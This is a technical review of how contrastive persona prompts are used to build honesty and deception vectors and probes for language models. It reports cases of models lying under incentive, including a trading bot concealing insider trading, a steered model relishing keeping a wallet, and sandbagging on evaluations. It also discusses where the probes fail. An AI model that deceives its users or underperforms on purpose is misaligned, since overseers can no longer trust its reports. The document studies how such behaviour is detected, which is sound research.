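# Persona and role-play framing in contrastive stimuli for language models

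## What a character adds to a contrastive prompt pair

A contrastive prompt pair is a pair of inputs to a language model that differ, as nearly as possible, in only one respect. Researchers run the model on both inputs, subtract one of the resulting internal states from the other, and treat the difference as the model's representation of whatever differed between the inputs. They have used this method to look for representations of honesty, deception, evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and truth. They hope to detect these things, or strengthen or weaken them, without relying on what the model writes.

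Many of these pairs present the concept through a character. To find a model's representation of honesty, a researcher asks the model to pretend to be an honest person and then a dishonest one. The two prompts differ in honesty, but they may also differ in how far the model must depart from its ordinary behaviour and in how the characters talk. The result could therefore reflect dishonesty, acting a part, or the speech habits of dishonest people in fiction. A lie detector that responds to acting will wrongly flag a bedtime story and miss lies told without role-play.

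### Activations, directions, probes and steering

A language model reads text in small units called tokens and passes each one through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has an activation, which is a list of numbers, often several thousand long. Each layer adds to a running sum called the residual stream, where researchers usually take their activations from. An activation is also a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) explain in *Where is the Mind?* that interpretability researchers treat directions in this space as meaningful: the further a point lies along a direction, the more prominent the matching property is in what the model is processing.

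Formality makes a simple example. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs an instruction to draft a professional email about quarterly performance with an instruction to text a friend about how the quarter went. Subtracting one activation from the other gives a direction, but a poor one, because an email also differs from a text message in length, layout and reader. So the researcher writes many pairs on different subjects and averages:

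v = (1/N) × Σ [h(x⁺) − h(x⁻)]

Here h(x⁺) is the activation under the formal prompt of a pair, h(x⁻) is the activation under the informal one, and N is the number of pairs. This is the difference of means. Averaging tends to cancel whatever is peculiar to one pair and keep what recurs in all of them. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) mostly applied principal component analysis to the differences instead, which finds the line along which they vary most. Training a linear classifier to tell formal from informal activations also gives a line.

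A direction v has two main uses. As a probe, it scores each new activation h by the dot product h · v, and a high score counts as a detection. In steering, the researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes and looks for a change in the text. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. When Zou and colleagues compared several directions for how pleasant a situation is, the one from logistic regression (a trained classifier) scored best as a probe but barely changed the model's behaviour in steering.

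### Three ways to write the pair

| Prompt pair | Character | What may differ besides the concept |
|---|---|---|
| "Pretend you're an honest person" / "Pretend you're a dishonest person" | One on each side | Which character it is, and how that character talks |
| "You are an evil assistant" / "You are a helpful assistant" | A new one on the first side, the usual one on the second | Acting a part or not; a villain's speech or an assistant's |
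| "Give a truthful answer" / "Give an untruthful answer" | None named | Mainly how odd the instruction is |

The first and third pairs come from Zou and colleagues. They used the pair of persons to extract an honesty direction, and the plain instructions to try to make a model more truthful. The pair of assistants simplifies the system prompts (standing instructions placed before a conversation) that Chen and colleagues used to build their "persona vectors" in 2025. Beckmann and Butlin describe that method as a contrast between prompting a model to exhibit a trait and prompting it to suppress the trait.

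*AntiPaSTO* (2026) uses pairs of prompts that share the question and the context and differ only in a persona phrase beginning "You are honest". Any difference at the end of the prompt must therefore come from that phrase. But the phrase both mentions honesty and tells the model who to be, so careful matching does not settle what such a pair measures.

### Three readings of the result

A direction labelled "deception" could be read in three ways. On the concept reading, it encodes deceiving, regardless of who does it or in what style. On the role reading, it encodes playing a character other than the default assistant, which is the helpful figure a chat model presents when nobody asks it to play someone else. On the register reading, it encodes a manner of speech, for example with theatrical villainy at one end and assistant politeness at the other.

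The readings differ on inputs that are easy to write. Two examples are a pirate who gives correct directions to the harbour and a cackling comic villain who correctly reports the boiling point of water. A third is a false answer about the capital of Australia from a model that has the right one, given in its usual voice with no character in the prompt.

| Input | Concept reading | Role reading | Register reading |
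|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless pirate | Low score | High score | High if the register is theatrical talk in general, low if it is menace |
| Lie with no character named | High score | Low score | Low score |
| Comic villain telling the truth | Low score | High score | High score |

The plain lie is the most useful of these, because it should score high only if the direction represents the concept. The pirate helps distinguish role from register, but only once the researcher has specified which register. For a direction labelled "evil", the researcher can replace the lie with something like a harmful plan in flat, businesslike prose, and the same predictions apply.

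A single direction can blend more than one reading, and if it does, we would expect the pirate to get a middling score.

### The measured difference as a sum

The blend can be written down. Call the average difference between the two sides of a pair D. Then

D = C + R + M + I

C, the concept difference, is the change in activation when the prompt switches from truth to falsehood while speaker and style stay fixed. R, the role difference, is the change when only the role switches, and M, the register difference, is the change when only the manner of speech switches. I, the interaction, is whatever appears only when these change together. For example, the model may represent a con man's lie differently from a lie told by an assistant following instructions, and anything specific to the con man's lie belongs in I.

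The equation holds by definition, because I is defined as the remainder. It is useful for identifying which of the four things a given design removes, but it does not imply that the model keeps them separate.

Adding more prompt pairs does not remove what a character adds to the contrast. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) relies on this to isolate the role itself. A model reflects on the same dialogue once as the user and once as the assistant, and averaging over many dialogues suppresses their content and keeps the role. When the target is honesty, the same averaging also keeps the role, because the character is in every pair. Rewording the instructions helps only a little. *Persona Matters* (2026) uses five variants of each instruction, which guards against the quirks of a single phrasing but does not remove the character's effect if all five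 put the model in the same character.

Matching the texts reduces M. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, with the same length, topic and syntax within each pair. Word choice and tone can still differ, so some of M probably remains.

R depends on how the characters are arranged. Suppose that playing any character moves the activation away from the default assistant along a common direction u, by a distance r that depends on the character. Then

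R = (r⁺ − r⁻) × u

The honest person and the dishonest person both move the model away from its default behavior, and R is zero if the two distances are equal. If the dishonest person is further away, the difference stays in the vector, so distances of 5 and 4 leave one unit of role-play. With "evil assistant" and "helpful assistant", the helpful assistant is already close to the model's default, so there is almost nothing to subtract and nearly all of the evil character's displacement stays in the vector. For the plain instructions, both distances should be small, so R should be small too.

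There is some evidence that honest and dishonest characters do not lie equally far from the default assistant. Mahadik and Skapars (2026), in *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, had a small Llama model answer questions as eight deceptive characters, seven honest ones and the default assistant. On the main axis of variation among them, the default assistant lay close to the honest group, which suggests that r⁻ is smaller than r⁺ and that part of R survives. The evidence is not strong, because the axis separates honest characters from deceptive ones. The assistant may sit near the honest group simply because it is honest, in which case its position reflects C. Mahadik and Skapars also leave open whether such clusters are real states of the model or products of how they built the axis.

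Contrasting two characters can cancel only the part of role-play they share. A dishonest person in fiction is often glib and self-interested as well, and those traits stay in the vector labelled "dishonesty". A model also may not play the character it is given. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a judge scored 28% of the responses from a Qwen model as fully in role, against 69%, 68% and 96% for Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. A second set of prompts, which put the role and an instruction to stay in character in the user's message, raised Qwen's score to 69%. The same pair of prompts can therefore carry a large role difference in one model and a small one in another.

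The sum also explains why ordinary success with a direction says little about which reading is right. The probe score splits in the same way as D:

h · D = h · C + h · R + h · M + h · I

A pirate can score high because of the second term even if the first contributes nothing. High accuracy on new pairs from the same template doesn't rule this out, because those pairs also contain all four terms. In steering, the researcher adds all four at once, so villainous text would be expected under any of the three readings. Distinguishing the readings requires comparisons that change one term and hold the others fixed, such as a lie with no character in the prompt.

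### Why a model can take on a character

All of this arises because a short phrase can broadly change how a model behaves. There are two hypotheses about why it can.

In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) hypothesize that language models group truthful sources into one persona and untruthful sources into another, and that models use this grouping to distinguish truth from falsehood without labelled text. Training text comes from many sources, some reliable and some not, and the reliable ones tend to share features such as formality. Identifying the kind of source helps a model predict the next word, which gives it a reason to learn these groupings.

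Part of the evidence comes from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. A probe on the question alone, before the model answered, predicted whether the answer would be truthful with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of about 65%. Training on truthful answers to some of the questions raised truthfulness on unrelated ones from 39% to 74%, and training on untruthful answers lowered it to about 10%. On a second set of misconceptions, truthful training raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, but untruthful training again lowered it substantially.

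A persona could explain these results, but so could something shallower. Joshi and colleagues think the probe was probably detecting style, or false assumptions built into the questions. They also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, and caution that the features behind their results could be spurious. The results could therefore reflect register instead of a persona.

Their toy experiment gives clearer results but is less realistic. They trained small models on arithmetic equations from invented authors, some of whom usually used the correct meaning of each operator while others usually used a wrong one. Probes for truthfulness worked better when the truthful authors formed a consistent group. Whichever author came first in the equation, probes could recover both the correct and the incorrect answer well above a control. The model seemed to compute both answers and then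 select the one that suited the author. If large models do the same, a prompt about a dishonest person could change which character a model plays without changing its factual knowledge. However, the toy models had an explicit label for each author, which ordinary text seldom provides.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, extend the idea to chat assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and that post-training, which turns it into an assistant, selects and refines one of them. Users then mostly interact with that character. Some of their evidence comes from features inside models that respond to human sycophancy or secrecy in ordinary text and also produce those behaviours in the assistant when researchers inject them. They note that this evidence may make their view look better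 supported than it is, because features carried over from pre-training may be easier to find than new ones, and they are unsure how complete their account is.

If Marks and colleagues are right, the default assistant is itself a character, so even a prompt that names no character involves a role. Their account also applies to prompts that simply instruct the model to give an untruthful answer. Models trained to write insecure code can turn hostile in unrelated conversations, but not when the training prompts openly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues explain that an obedient assistant would write insecure code on request, so doing so is no evidence of malice. By the same reasoning, a lie on request should leave the default assistant in place and keep R small, while an unrequested lie would suggest a different speaker and add some role difference. This extrapolates from training to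 prompting, but it means that the activations may sometimes reflect a difference in character even when the prompts name none.

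## The honesty vector built from an honest and a dishonest person

In 2023 Zou and colleagues extracted an honesty vector from a chat model by telling it to pretend to be an honest person and a dishonest person. Later researchers reused their wording, their statements or both, some of them to train deception probes.

### From two people to one vector

The user's turn reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", or the same sentence with "a dishonest person". Zou and colleagues, rather than the model, then supplied the beginning of a true statement in the assistant's turn. They took these statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection of true and false sentences.

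One of the statements is that the Earth's atmosphere protects us from harmful radiation from the sun. The procedure cuts it off after the first token, then after the second, and so on. At each cut the researchers record the activation at the last token twice, once under each prompt, and subtract:

d(i, k) = h(honest, first k tokens of statement i) − h(dishonest, first k tokens of statement i)

A statement of a dozen words therefore supplies at least a dozen differences. The researchers rescale the differences to equal length and run principal component analysis on all of them, and the first component is the honesty vector. They found that 5 to 128 stimuli were usually enough across their tasks.

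They also reverse the sign of every second difference before running principal component analysis, which normally begins by subtracting the average. If every difference pointed from dishonesty to honesty, that subtraction would remove what they have in common. With half of them reversed, the average is close to zero and the shared part shows up as the main axis of variation. The analysis doesn't determine which end of that axis is the honest one, so the researchers use the labels to set the sign.

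On held-out examples, the vector distinguished the honest prompt from the dishonest one with over 90% accuracy. The activations therefore contain information about the instruction, and the vector can detect it even if the model never lies.

### What identical text rules out

The model reads the same text under both prompts, so the vector cannot come from the text's topic, length, vocabulary or truth. If the honest person had recited true sentences and the dishonest person false ones, a direction that only separated true sentences from false ones would have passed the same test. Using identical text also removes most of the difference in register, because neither character speaks in its own voice.

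Every statement in the set is true, including those attributed to the dishonest person. The vector must therefore reflect some stance that the prompt induces in the model. The model may be preparing to generate something false. After "The Earth's atmosphere protects us from", an honest speaker would go on to radiation and a dishonest one might go on to something else, and the model uses the activation at that point to choose the next word. The activation may instead represent who is speaking, or it may register a mismatch, because a dishonest person reciting correct facts makes for strange text. It may also simply carry forward the word "dishonest" from a few tokens earlier.

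All of these would produce accuracy above 90%. Varying where the statement is cut off could help distinguish them. After the single word "The", a model is unlikely to have prepared a particular falsehood, so a large difference there would suggest the character, a general intention to deceive or the leftover word. A difference that grew as the statement approached its factual claim would be more consistent with the model preparing a lie.

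### Templates with and without a character

Zou and colleagues used characters in only some of their templates. They distinguish concepts, which a model can recognise in a text, from functions, which are things a model does. For concepts, they show the model a text and ask about it. For truthfulness, they ask the model to consider how truthful an answer is, and end the template just where the model would have to state the amount. For functions, they tell the model to behave in one of two ways.

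| Subject | Concept template asks about | Function template names |
|---|---|---|
| Truth and honesty | The truthfulness of an answer | An honest person / a dishonest person |
| Morality | The acceptability of an action | A highly moral person / a highly immoral person |
| Power | The amount of power in a scenario | An ambitious, power-seeking person / a docile, power-aversive person |

The concept templates contain no character, but they measure the model's judgement of a text rather than its conduct. In the paper's terms, a truthful statement matches the facts and an honest one matches what the speaker believes. A model can judge correctly that an answer is false without any tendency to give false answers itself. For morality and power, Zou and colleagues found that function templates tracked the model's own inclinations better than concept templates did. The researchers therefore used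 characters where they wanted to measure the model's conduct.

A function template does not need a character. It can simply instruct the model to give a truthful or an untruthful answer. The same researchers tested that contrast on the hardest multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. Adding a fixed vector raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 31.0% to 34.1%, and recomputing the contrast for each question raised it to 47.9%. The 13-billion-parameter model improved from 35.9% to 42.4% with the fixed vector and to 54.0% with the recomputed contrast. Simply asking the models to be truthful did not help. A contrast can therefore change behaviour in the intended direction without a named person, although we cannot tell from these figures whether the pair of persons would have done better or worse.

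### Tests with an incentive to lie

A more demanding test of the honesty vector omits the instruction and gives the model a reason to lie. Zou and colleagues told Vicuna-33B-Uncensored, an open chat model, that it had copied a friend's homework, and asked what it would tell the teacher. The model admitted copying the homework. In another prompt, they told it that it had killed a person and did not want to get caught, and asked what it would tell the police. The model claimed self-defence. Over the first 40 tokens of each answer, the vector measured clearly more dishonesty in the second answer.

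No dishonest person appears in either prompt, which favours the concept reading. But both prompts give the model a character to play, and a killer is presumably further from the default assistant than a pupil who copies homework. The answers also differ in subject, since only one is about violence. Because the two answers differ in so many ways, all three readings remain possible.

In another example, a student has destroyed the teacher's gradebook and must report a grade that was really a D−. The model first reported the D−. When the user added that the student needed to avoid a bad grade, the model claimed a B+ and the dishonesty score rose. Although this is a single example, the character and setting stay the same and only the temptation grows, so a difference in role explains less of the result.

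For these longer texts, the researchers built a lie detector by summing the vector's scores, with the sign reversed, over the middle 20 layers. The detector also responded when the model was only talking about lying, such as when it remarked in the honest answer that it might be tempting to lie and "say that I did better". Zou and colleagues acknowledged that this complicates lie detection and left a fuller evaluation to later work. Their immorality vector similarly responded to the words "use the gun" in harmless outputs.

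The critical commentary *On Scott Alexander's description of Representation Engineering* offers the guess that, as a probe, the direction detects whether there is lying in the text, and that steering with it makes the model behave as if the text already contained lies. Neither is the same as the model being about to lie. This would be a version of the concept reading, but the concept would be much less useful for monitoring, because such a detector would also respond to an accurate newspaper report about a fraudster. The commentary adds that the method finds the intended concept only if that concept is what mainly varies in the data. This is hard to guarantee when each pair swaps one person for another.

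Steering worked in every case Zou and colleagues report. When they subtracted the vector, a model placed the world's highest mountain in the United States. When they added it, a model gave Mount Everest's correct location, the Himalayas, despite having been told to lie. They rightly regard this as causal evidence that the vector matters for honesty. But a model playing an honest character would also answer correctly, so the experiment does not show whether the vector represents honesty itself or an honest character.

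### A slot for any adjective

Theia Vogel turned the method into a short script in 2024. Her tutorial on vgel.me, *Representation Engineering Mistral-7B an Acid Trip*, came with a software library that could build a vector for Mistral-7B, a small open model, in about a minute. The script takes roughly 300 true facts from Zou and colleagues, truncates them in the same way, and fills the blank in "Pretend you're an … person making statements about the world." The blank is named "persona" in the code, and Vogel filled it with "honest" and "untruthful" for the first vector.

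Vogel also used the template to make vectors from a left-wing and a right-wing person, a person from the far future and one from the distant past, and a car dealership's assistant and a random person with no interest in cars. The results were often caricatures. With the distant-past vector, Mistral named a new Roman-made heaven as a recent scientific breakthrough. This causes no confusion when the researcher wants a character, such as a person from the distant past. But the template treats honesty the same way, even though the default assistant can lie or tell the truth without taking on another character.

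The honesty vector's effect depended on the steering strength. Vogel asked Mistral what it would tell its boss after a late party had made it late for work. At a strength of −1.5, the model claimed that the party had been a work event, which is a sensible lie. At −2, it said that the sky was green, that it had spent the previous evening on the moon and that the pencil in its pocket was a secret weapon. At +3, it stopped making sense and kept returning to a global pandemic. The absurd lies at −2 sound like a comic liar, as the role or register reading would predict, but steering too strongly can also distort a model's output in general. They are therefore weak evidence that the vector encodes a character.

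Another result in the vgel.me tutorial is harder to explain. Vogel asked Mistral whether someone who wants to know how to avoid prison has honest intentions. Mistral answered yes after Vogel added the honesty vector and no after Vogel subtracted it, so the vector changed the model's judgement of another person. This is close to what the commentary's account of lying in the text would predict, because a vector for honesty as a topic would affect judgements about anyone. A role reading is less natural here, though an honest character might also be more trusting. Vogel offered no explanation, and the result rests on a single question.

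She also doubted the template, writing that "Pretend you're an X person" is about the most obvious way to elicit a concept and so probably not the best. Two of her other vectors support this. For a vector about psychedelic drugs, she had to write "sober from psychedelic drugs" because "sober" alone brought in alcohol. Her vector for self-awareness picked up human emotion, and she had found no wording that avoided it.

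### What else sets the detector off

The evidence so far mostly concerned whether the vector responds to lies. In 2024 a researcher rebuilt the detector on Mistral-7B to test how often it responds when nobody is lying. The training prompts again asked the model to pretend to be an honest or an untruthful person, and again used statements from Azaria and Mitchell. The detector combined the vectors from different layers with weights learned on a separate set of facts and lies. GPT-4 wrote most of the test prompts.

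| Prompts | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for a fact or a lie | 20 pairs | Responds to lies, not to facts |
| Factual questions and unanswerable ones | 143 | Responds to invented answers |
| Requests for fiction or factual writing | 20 of each | Responds to fiction much more than to factual writing |
| Coding and reasoning | A few ad hoc examples | Often responds to correct answers |
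| Opinions, with objective questions for comparison | 30 objective questions, plus the opinions | Mostly silent on opinions, but responds to "no" |

The first set comes close to testing plain lies, which only the concept reading predicts the vector will detect. The prompt "Tell me a lie about the Eiffel Tower" names no character. On a scale from 0 for complete dishonesty to 1 for complete honesty, about three quarters of the tokens in the lies scored below 0.1, and about three quarters of those in the facts scored above 0.8. For Mistral-7B, this is strong evidence that the vector encodes more than role-play.

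For two prompts in this set, the model did not fabricate anything as asked, and the detector did not respond. One prompt asked for a fabrication about Shakespeare's works, and the model instead wrote an accurate sentence about his importance. These failures strengthen the evidence, because the detector should have responded if the word "lie" or the request for a fabrication were enough to trigger it. However, the detector did respond when the model accurately described a popular misconception before correcting it. Zou and colleagues had seen the same problem with talk about falsehood.

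The unanswerable questions were about things that do not exist, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". Mistral made up answers, and the detector responded. The gap was smaller for more ordinary questions about who wrote or painted something, which suggests that the fairy-tale style of some prompts contributed. A strict version of the concept reading does not predict that the detector would respond to invented answers. Lying involves saying what one believes to be false, and a model that invents a recipe for an imaginary potion may have no belief about it. The vector seems to cover making things up more generally.

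Fiction gives similar evidence. When the model was asked for a science-fiction story about a robot's first emotions, the detector classified its text as dishonest, although the story would deceive nobody. Both the role and the register reading predict this, because a storyteller is not the default assistant and does not talk like one. But a vector for making things up would also respond to the story. An example with a pirate who gives correct directions would distinguish the first two explanations from the third, because the pirate is a character but makes nothing up. None of the five sets contained such an example.

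The results on code fit none of the three readings well. The detector responded when Mistral correctly wrote a Python function that prints "do as i say" ten times, and much less when the phrase was "hello world". It responded when the model correctly subtracted 3 "qubiots" from 10, but not when the unit was dollars. In these answers the model was correct and spoke as its usual assistant, without lying, playing a character or using an unusual register.

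The researcher suggested that the detector responds whenever the model is not retrieving a fact. A model can reproduce a "hello world" program almost from memory because such programs are so common, but it can't do the same with sums about qubiots. The training data could plausibly explain this response, though nobody has confirmed it. Every training statement was an encyclopedic fact, so the model could complete it from memory under the honest prompt but had to be ready to depart from memory under the dishonest one. Honesty and recall therefore always occurred together, and the vector could pick up either. Using identical text under both prompts does not prevent this, but adding arithmetic, code and stories to the training set under both prompts might.

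Opinions don't fit this explanation easily, because the detector rarely flagged them. The researcher suggested that a model's opinions may be the most common ones on the internet, so stating them would be close to recall. That is possible, but it makes the explanation rather hard to refute.

The last set also revealed that the detector was biased against the word "no". Ten of the objective questions, such as whether dogs can breathe underwater, had negative answers, and the detector responded to those correct answers. To check for the bias, the researcher asked the model whether it liked dogs and forced its answer. A forced "no" triggered the detector, but a forced "yes" did not. The dishonest prompt may prepare the model to deny things, in which case the vector would also capture some denial. This would be a register effect, though a much milder one than theatrical villainy.

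A detector built in the same way on Phi-3-mini, another small model, behaved differently. It detected requested lies once the researcher had got around the model's refusals, but mostly did not respond to invented answers, fiction, code or reasoning, even when the reasoning was wrong. On Wizard-Vicuna 7B, the detector responded to lies and to correct code but did not separate invented answers from real ones. The Phi-3 result seems to fit the concept reading better, unless the vector is too narrow to generalise beyond requested lies. So even with the same template and facts, "the honesty vector" differs between models. The test sets were small, and the researcher cautioned that the detector might not match the original implementation exactly.

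### Teaching the detector to ignore fiction

The same researcher then tried to fix the Mistral detector by pairing each lie in the training data twice, once with a fact and once with a passage of fiction that Mistral had written. Both the facts and the fiction counted as honest, so a direction that separated lies from both should no longer respond to stories.

Neither principal component analysis nor the difference of means found a vector that separated lies from both fiction and facts. With principal component analysis, neither kind of pair separated cleanly in the middle layers, where the original vector had worked well. In a late layer, the pairs of fiction and lies separated strongly but the pairs of facts and lies only a little, and the resulting detector could no longer tell requested lies from requested facts. Both methods pick up whatever differs most within the pairs. A story and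 a lie about geography differ in nearly every word, so the new pairs lacked the identical text that made the original design attractive.

Logistic regression succeeded because it uses the labels to fit a boundary to all the examples, so it can ignore a large difference that doesn't help separate them. In a middle layer, it separated lies from both facts and fiction almost perfectly. The new detector classified stories as honest, and its scores for invented answers fell between honest and dishonest.

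The fix did not work for reasoning and code. The detector still responded to correct answers there, and it still scored "hello world" higher than "do as i say". If a single factor, such as role-play, had caused the original problem, removing it with stories might have helped elsewhere too. The result suggests several separate factors, each of which would need its own counterexamples in the training data.

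The researcher also replaced the two people with a concept template, which has no character. The resulting detector was much worse at separating requested lies from requested facts, even on the original data.

### Using the contrast to change a model

In *Representation Tuning*, Ackerman (2024) used a similar contrast to alter a model permanently. Ackerman told Llama-2-13b-chat in one system prompt to pretend that it was always honest, no matter what, and in another to pretend to be "dishonest when it serves you". Each prompt preceded the same true-or-false question and an answer, which was correct for the honest character and wrong for the dishonest one.

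The text was therefore not identical, but the difference in the answers probably did not matter. Ackerman took the activation for steering and tuning just before the word "Answer". Models of this type process text from left to right, so that activation cannot depend on the answer that follows. Any difference between the two sides must come from the system prompts, which differ in more than honesty because the second character is dishonest out of self-interest.

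Ackerman then trained copies of the model to align their activations with the vector or its opposite, while a second, weaker training signal rewarded the matching answers. The prompts in this training named no character. For comparison, Ackerman trained other copies only on the correct or incorrect answers. Ackerman then tested all the copies on open-ended prompts, including 21 that gave them a reason to lie. In one, a travel agent on commission must say whether customers have complained about a dirty resort.

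Two other language models compared the copies' answers to those 21 prompts with the original model's. One judged the original more honest than the copy trained towards dishonesty in 81% of cases, and the other in 86%. The vector's effect therefore extended well beyond true-or-false questions. The copy trained only on wrong answers did not differ significantly from the original.

The dishonest copy did more than lie. Asked what it would do with a lost wallet full of cash, it chose to keep the wallet, planned a nice dinner and asked, "Who needs a conscience when you can have cash?" Keeping a wallet is selfish, but it isn't a lie. Ackerman remarks on the "relish" with which the models adopt their role. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that a vector from such a contrast can carry a character, in this case one that resembles the character in the system prompt. But it is a chosen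 example, and the question itself invited the model to imagine being somebody. The honest copy's most striking answer advised a parent to tell a child that Santa Claus is not a real person, which plain honesty would explain just as well as a character would.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, used the contrast to try to reduce lying under pressure. They trained two Llama 2 models to move their activations from those under a dishonest prompt towards those under an honest one, then counted how often the models, under pressure, contradicted what they had said without it. Honesty scores rose by 6.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 13.1% for the 13-billion one. A system prompt that asked a helpful assistant to be honest and truthful raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%, so the training worked better than the prompt only for the larger model. Neither result shows what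 the contrast encodes, because the score would improve whether the model was playing an honest character or was an assistant that had simply stopped lying.

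## Deception probes trained on an honest and a deceptive person

In 2025 Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a deception detector on almost the same pair of people. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* reports that the detector did very well on the chat model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in settings such as concealed insider trading. Other researchers have since found settings in which it scores honest answers as more deceptive than lies, and these failures show more about what it detects than its successes do.

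### Two training sets

The first training set reuses the two prompts and the true statements from Zou and colleagues. The main change is in how the activations are used. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) explains that every token of a statement except the last five becomes a separate training example. A logistic regression then learns to predict which of the two prompts came before the statement.

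Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* that leaving out the end of the statement makes the probe rely on whatever the prompt has changed. At "The blue whale is the", for example, the model has not yet read the word that makes the sentence true or false.

Because every statement is true, the honest person follows the instruction by reciting it and the dishonest person breaks it. Every example labelled "deceptive" is therefore also disobedient, and a direction that detected only disobedience could score perfectly in training. Leaving out the last five tokens should weaken this signal, because the disobedience is certain only once the statement is complete, though in a long statement it may be apparent earlier.

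The second training set drops the instruction to be honest or dishonest. It uses simple role-play scenarios in which a character has a concrete reason to tell the truth or to deceive somebody, and the probe learns to predict which the model did. Both sides of the contrast now have a character, so more of the role difference should cancel. Unlike the first set, this one compares replies that actually deceive with replies that don't, but these replies also differ in wording.

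### Insider trading, sandbagging and ordinary chat

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes the insider-trading test. The model plays a trading bot called Alpha and receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie. Another test involves sandbagging, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation of one's abilities. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scored answers that Llama had written itself.

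They measured success with AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value below 0.5 means the detector tends to score honest answers higher. The probe's AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999 on their test sets. When they set its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers.

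The insider-trading result is evidence that the probe detects more than role-play. Alpha is the same character whether it confesses or lies, so a probe that detected only role-play would have little basis for separating the two answers. But GPT-4o did about as well from the transcript alone, although the researchers had spent more effort on improving the probe than on this comparison. The probe may therefore be responding to cues in the text rather than to a hidden intention.

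The researchers also reported that honest answers in the deception tests scored well above ordinary chat, so the probe may partly detect text about deception rather than deception. A threshold that gives 1% false alarms on recipes and homework help may therefore give many more when an honest model discusses a temptation to lie. Some false alarms on plainly honest answers had no obvious explanation.

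*Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) followed this up by comparing monitors that read only the text with monitors that also had a probe. Natarajan and colleagues report that the probes in that paper often flagged harmless fiction and role-play. The honesty detector on Mistral had also flagged fiction. It is again unclear whether the cause is role-play or any made-up content, since a character in a role-play usually has an invented life.

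### Fifty-seven ways to word the pair

Natarajan and colleagues then tested how much a probe's score depends on the prompt. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B-IT, a smaller model, varying the pair of prompts, the set of facts, the layer, and the tokens from which they took activations. In an analysis of variance, which divides the differences in score among these causes, the prompt pair accounted for 70.6%, the layer for 2.7%, the facts for 2.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.6%.

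Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the 57 alternative pairs. Sixteen target a specific kind of deception, such as white lies, concealment or forgery. Seven are controls for behaviour that is not deceptive. The other 34 vary the wording of honesty and dishonesty in general, and three of their groups come close to the comparison that would separate a character from an instruction:

| Wording | Honest prompt | Dishonest prompt |
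|---|---|---|
| Identity | "You are an AI designed to be fundamentally truthful" | The same sentence with "deceptive" in place of "truthful" |
| Role | "Your role is to provide factual and accurate information" | The same sentence with "false and inaccurate" in place of "factual and accurate" |
| Instruction | "Always tell the truth" | "Always tell lies" |

Comparing probes trained on the identity pairs with probes trained on the plain instructions would show whether the character helps or hurts. Natarajan and colleagues report their results by kind of deception, not by wording, so the 70.6% cannot be divided between the two.

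The default pair of people was compared with the sixteen kinds of deception on ten test sets, several of them from the MASK benchmark of lying under pressure.

| Test set | Default pair of people | Best pair for a kind of deception |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
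| Persuading a user of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Mean of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

Some of the gain in the last column must come from trying many pairs, because the researchers ran every pair on each test set and reported the best result. A fairer comparison uses the best single pair, which they chose using 150 examples kept out of the final tests. It beat the default pair on average, but by less than the pairs picked separately for each test set. Probes trained directly on examples from a test set reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten test sets, so the activations contain information that separates the answers, though some of it may be specific to each test set.

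Natarajan and colleagues conclude that different kinds of deception need different probes. But their sixteen alternative prompt pairs differ from the default pair in two ways, because they specify a kind of deception and they don't name a person. For example, the pair for overt lies tells the model to state the ground truth exactly as given or to state the opposite, and the pair for evasion tells it to answer directly or to deflect. On every test set, at least one alternative beat the default pair. The improvement could come from naming the right kind of deception, dropping the character, or both. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that something other than the kind of deception could explain their results. Testing a set of sixteen characters, such as "a person who tells white lies" and "a person who conceals things", would separate the two explanations.

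### Whether the probes detect intent

The paper also makes the stronger claim that these probes capture the intent to deceive. It argues that changing the facts changes only the content, while changing the prompts changes the kind of intent. Since the prompts matter much more than the facts, it concludes that the probes must be detecting intent.

This does not follow, because the prompts change more than intent. "Pretend you are a deceptive person" and "Pretend you are an honest person" also differ in the character, the expected manner of speech and whether a true statement obeys the instruction. The facts are the same on both sides of every pair, so we would expect them to have little effect under any interpretation. The concept, role and register interpretations all predict that the prompt pair will explain most of the variance, and so does the hypothesis that the probe detects disobedience.

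The seven control pairs could have provided better evidence. They cover clarifying, hallucinating, admitting ignorance, joking, taking words literally, protecting privacy and role-play. Natarajan and colleagues compared the scores that different probes gave to the same answers. The control probes' scores correlated fairly well with one another (0.47 to 0.84) and formed a group separate from those of all the deception probes. The researchers take this as a sign that the deception directions are meaningful.

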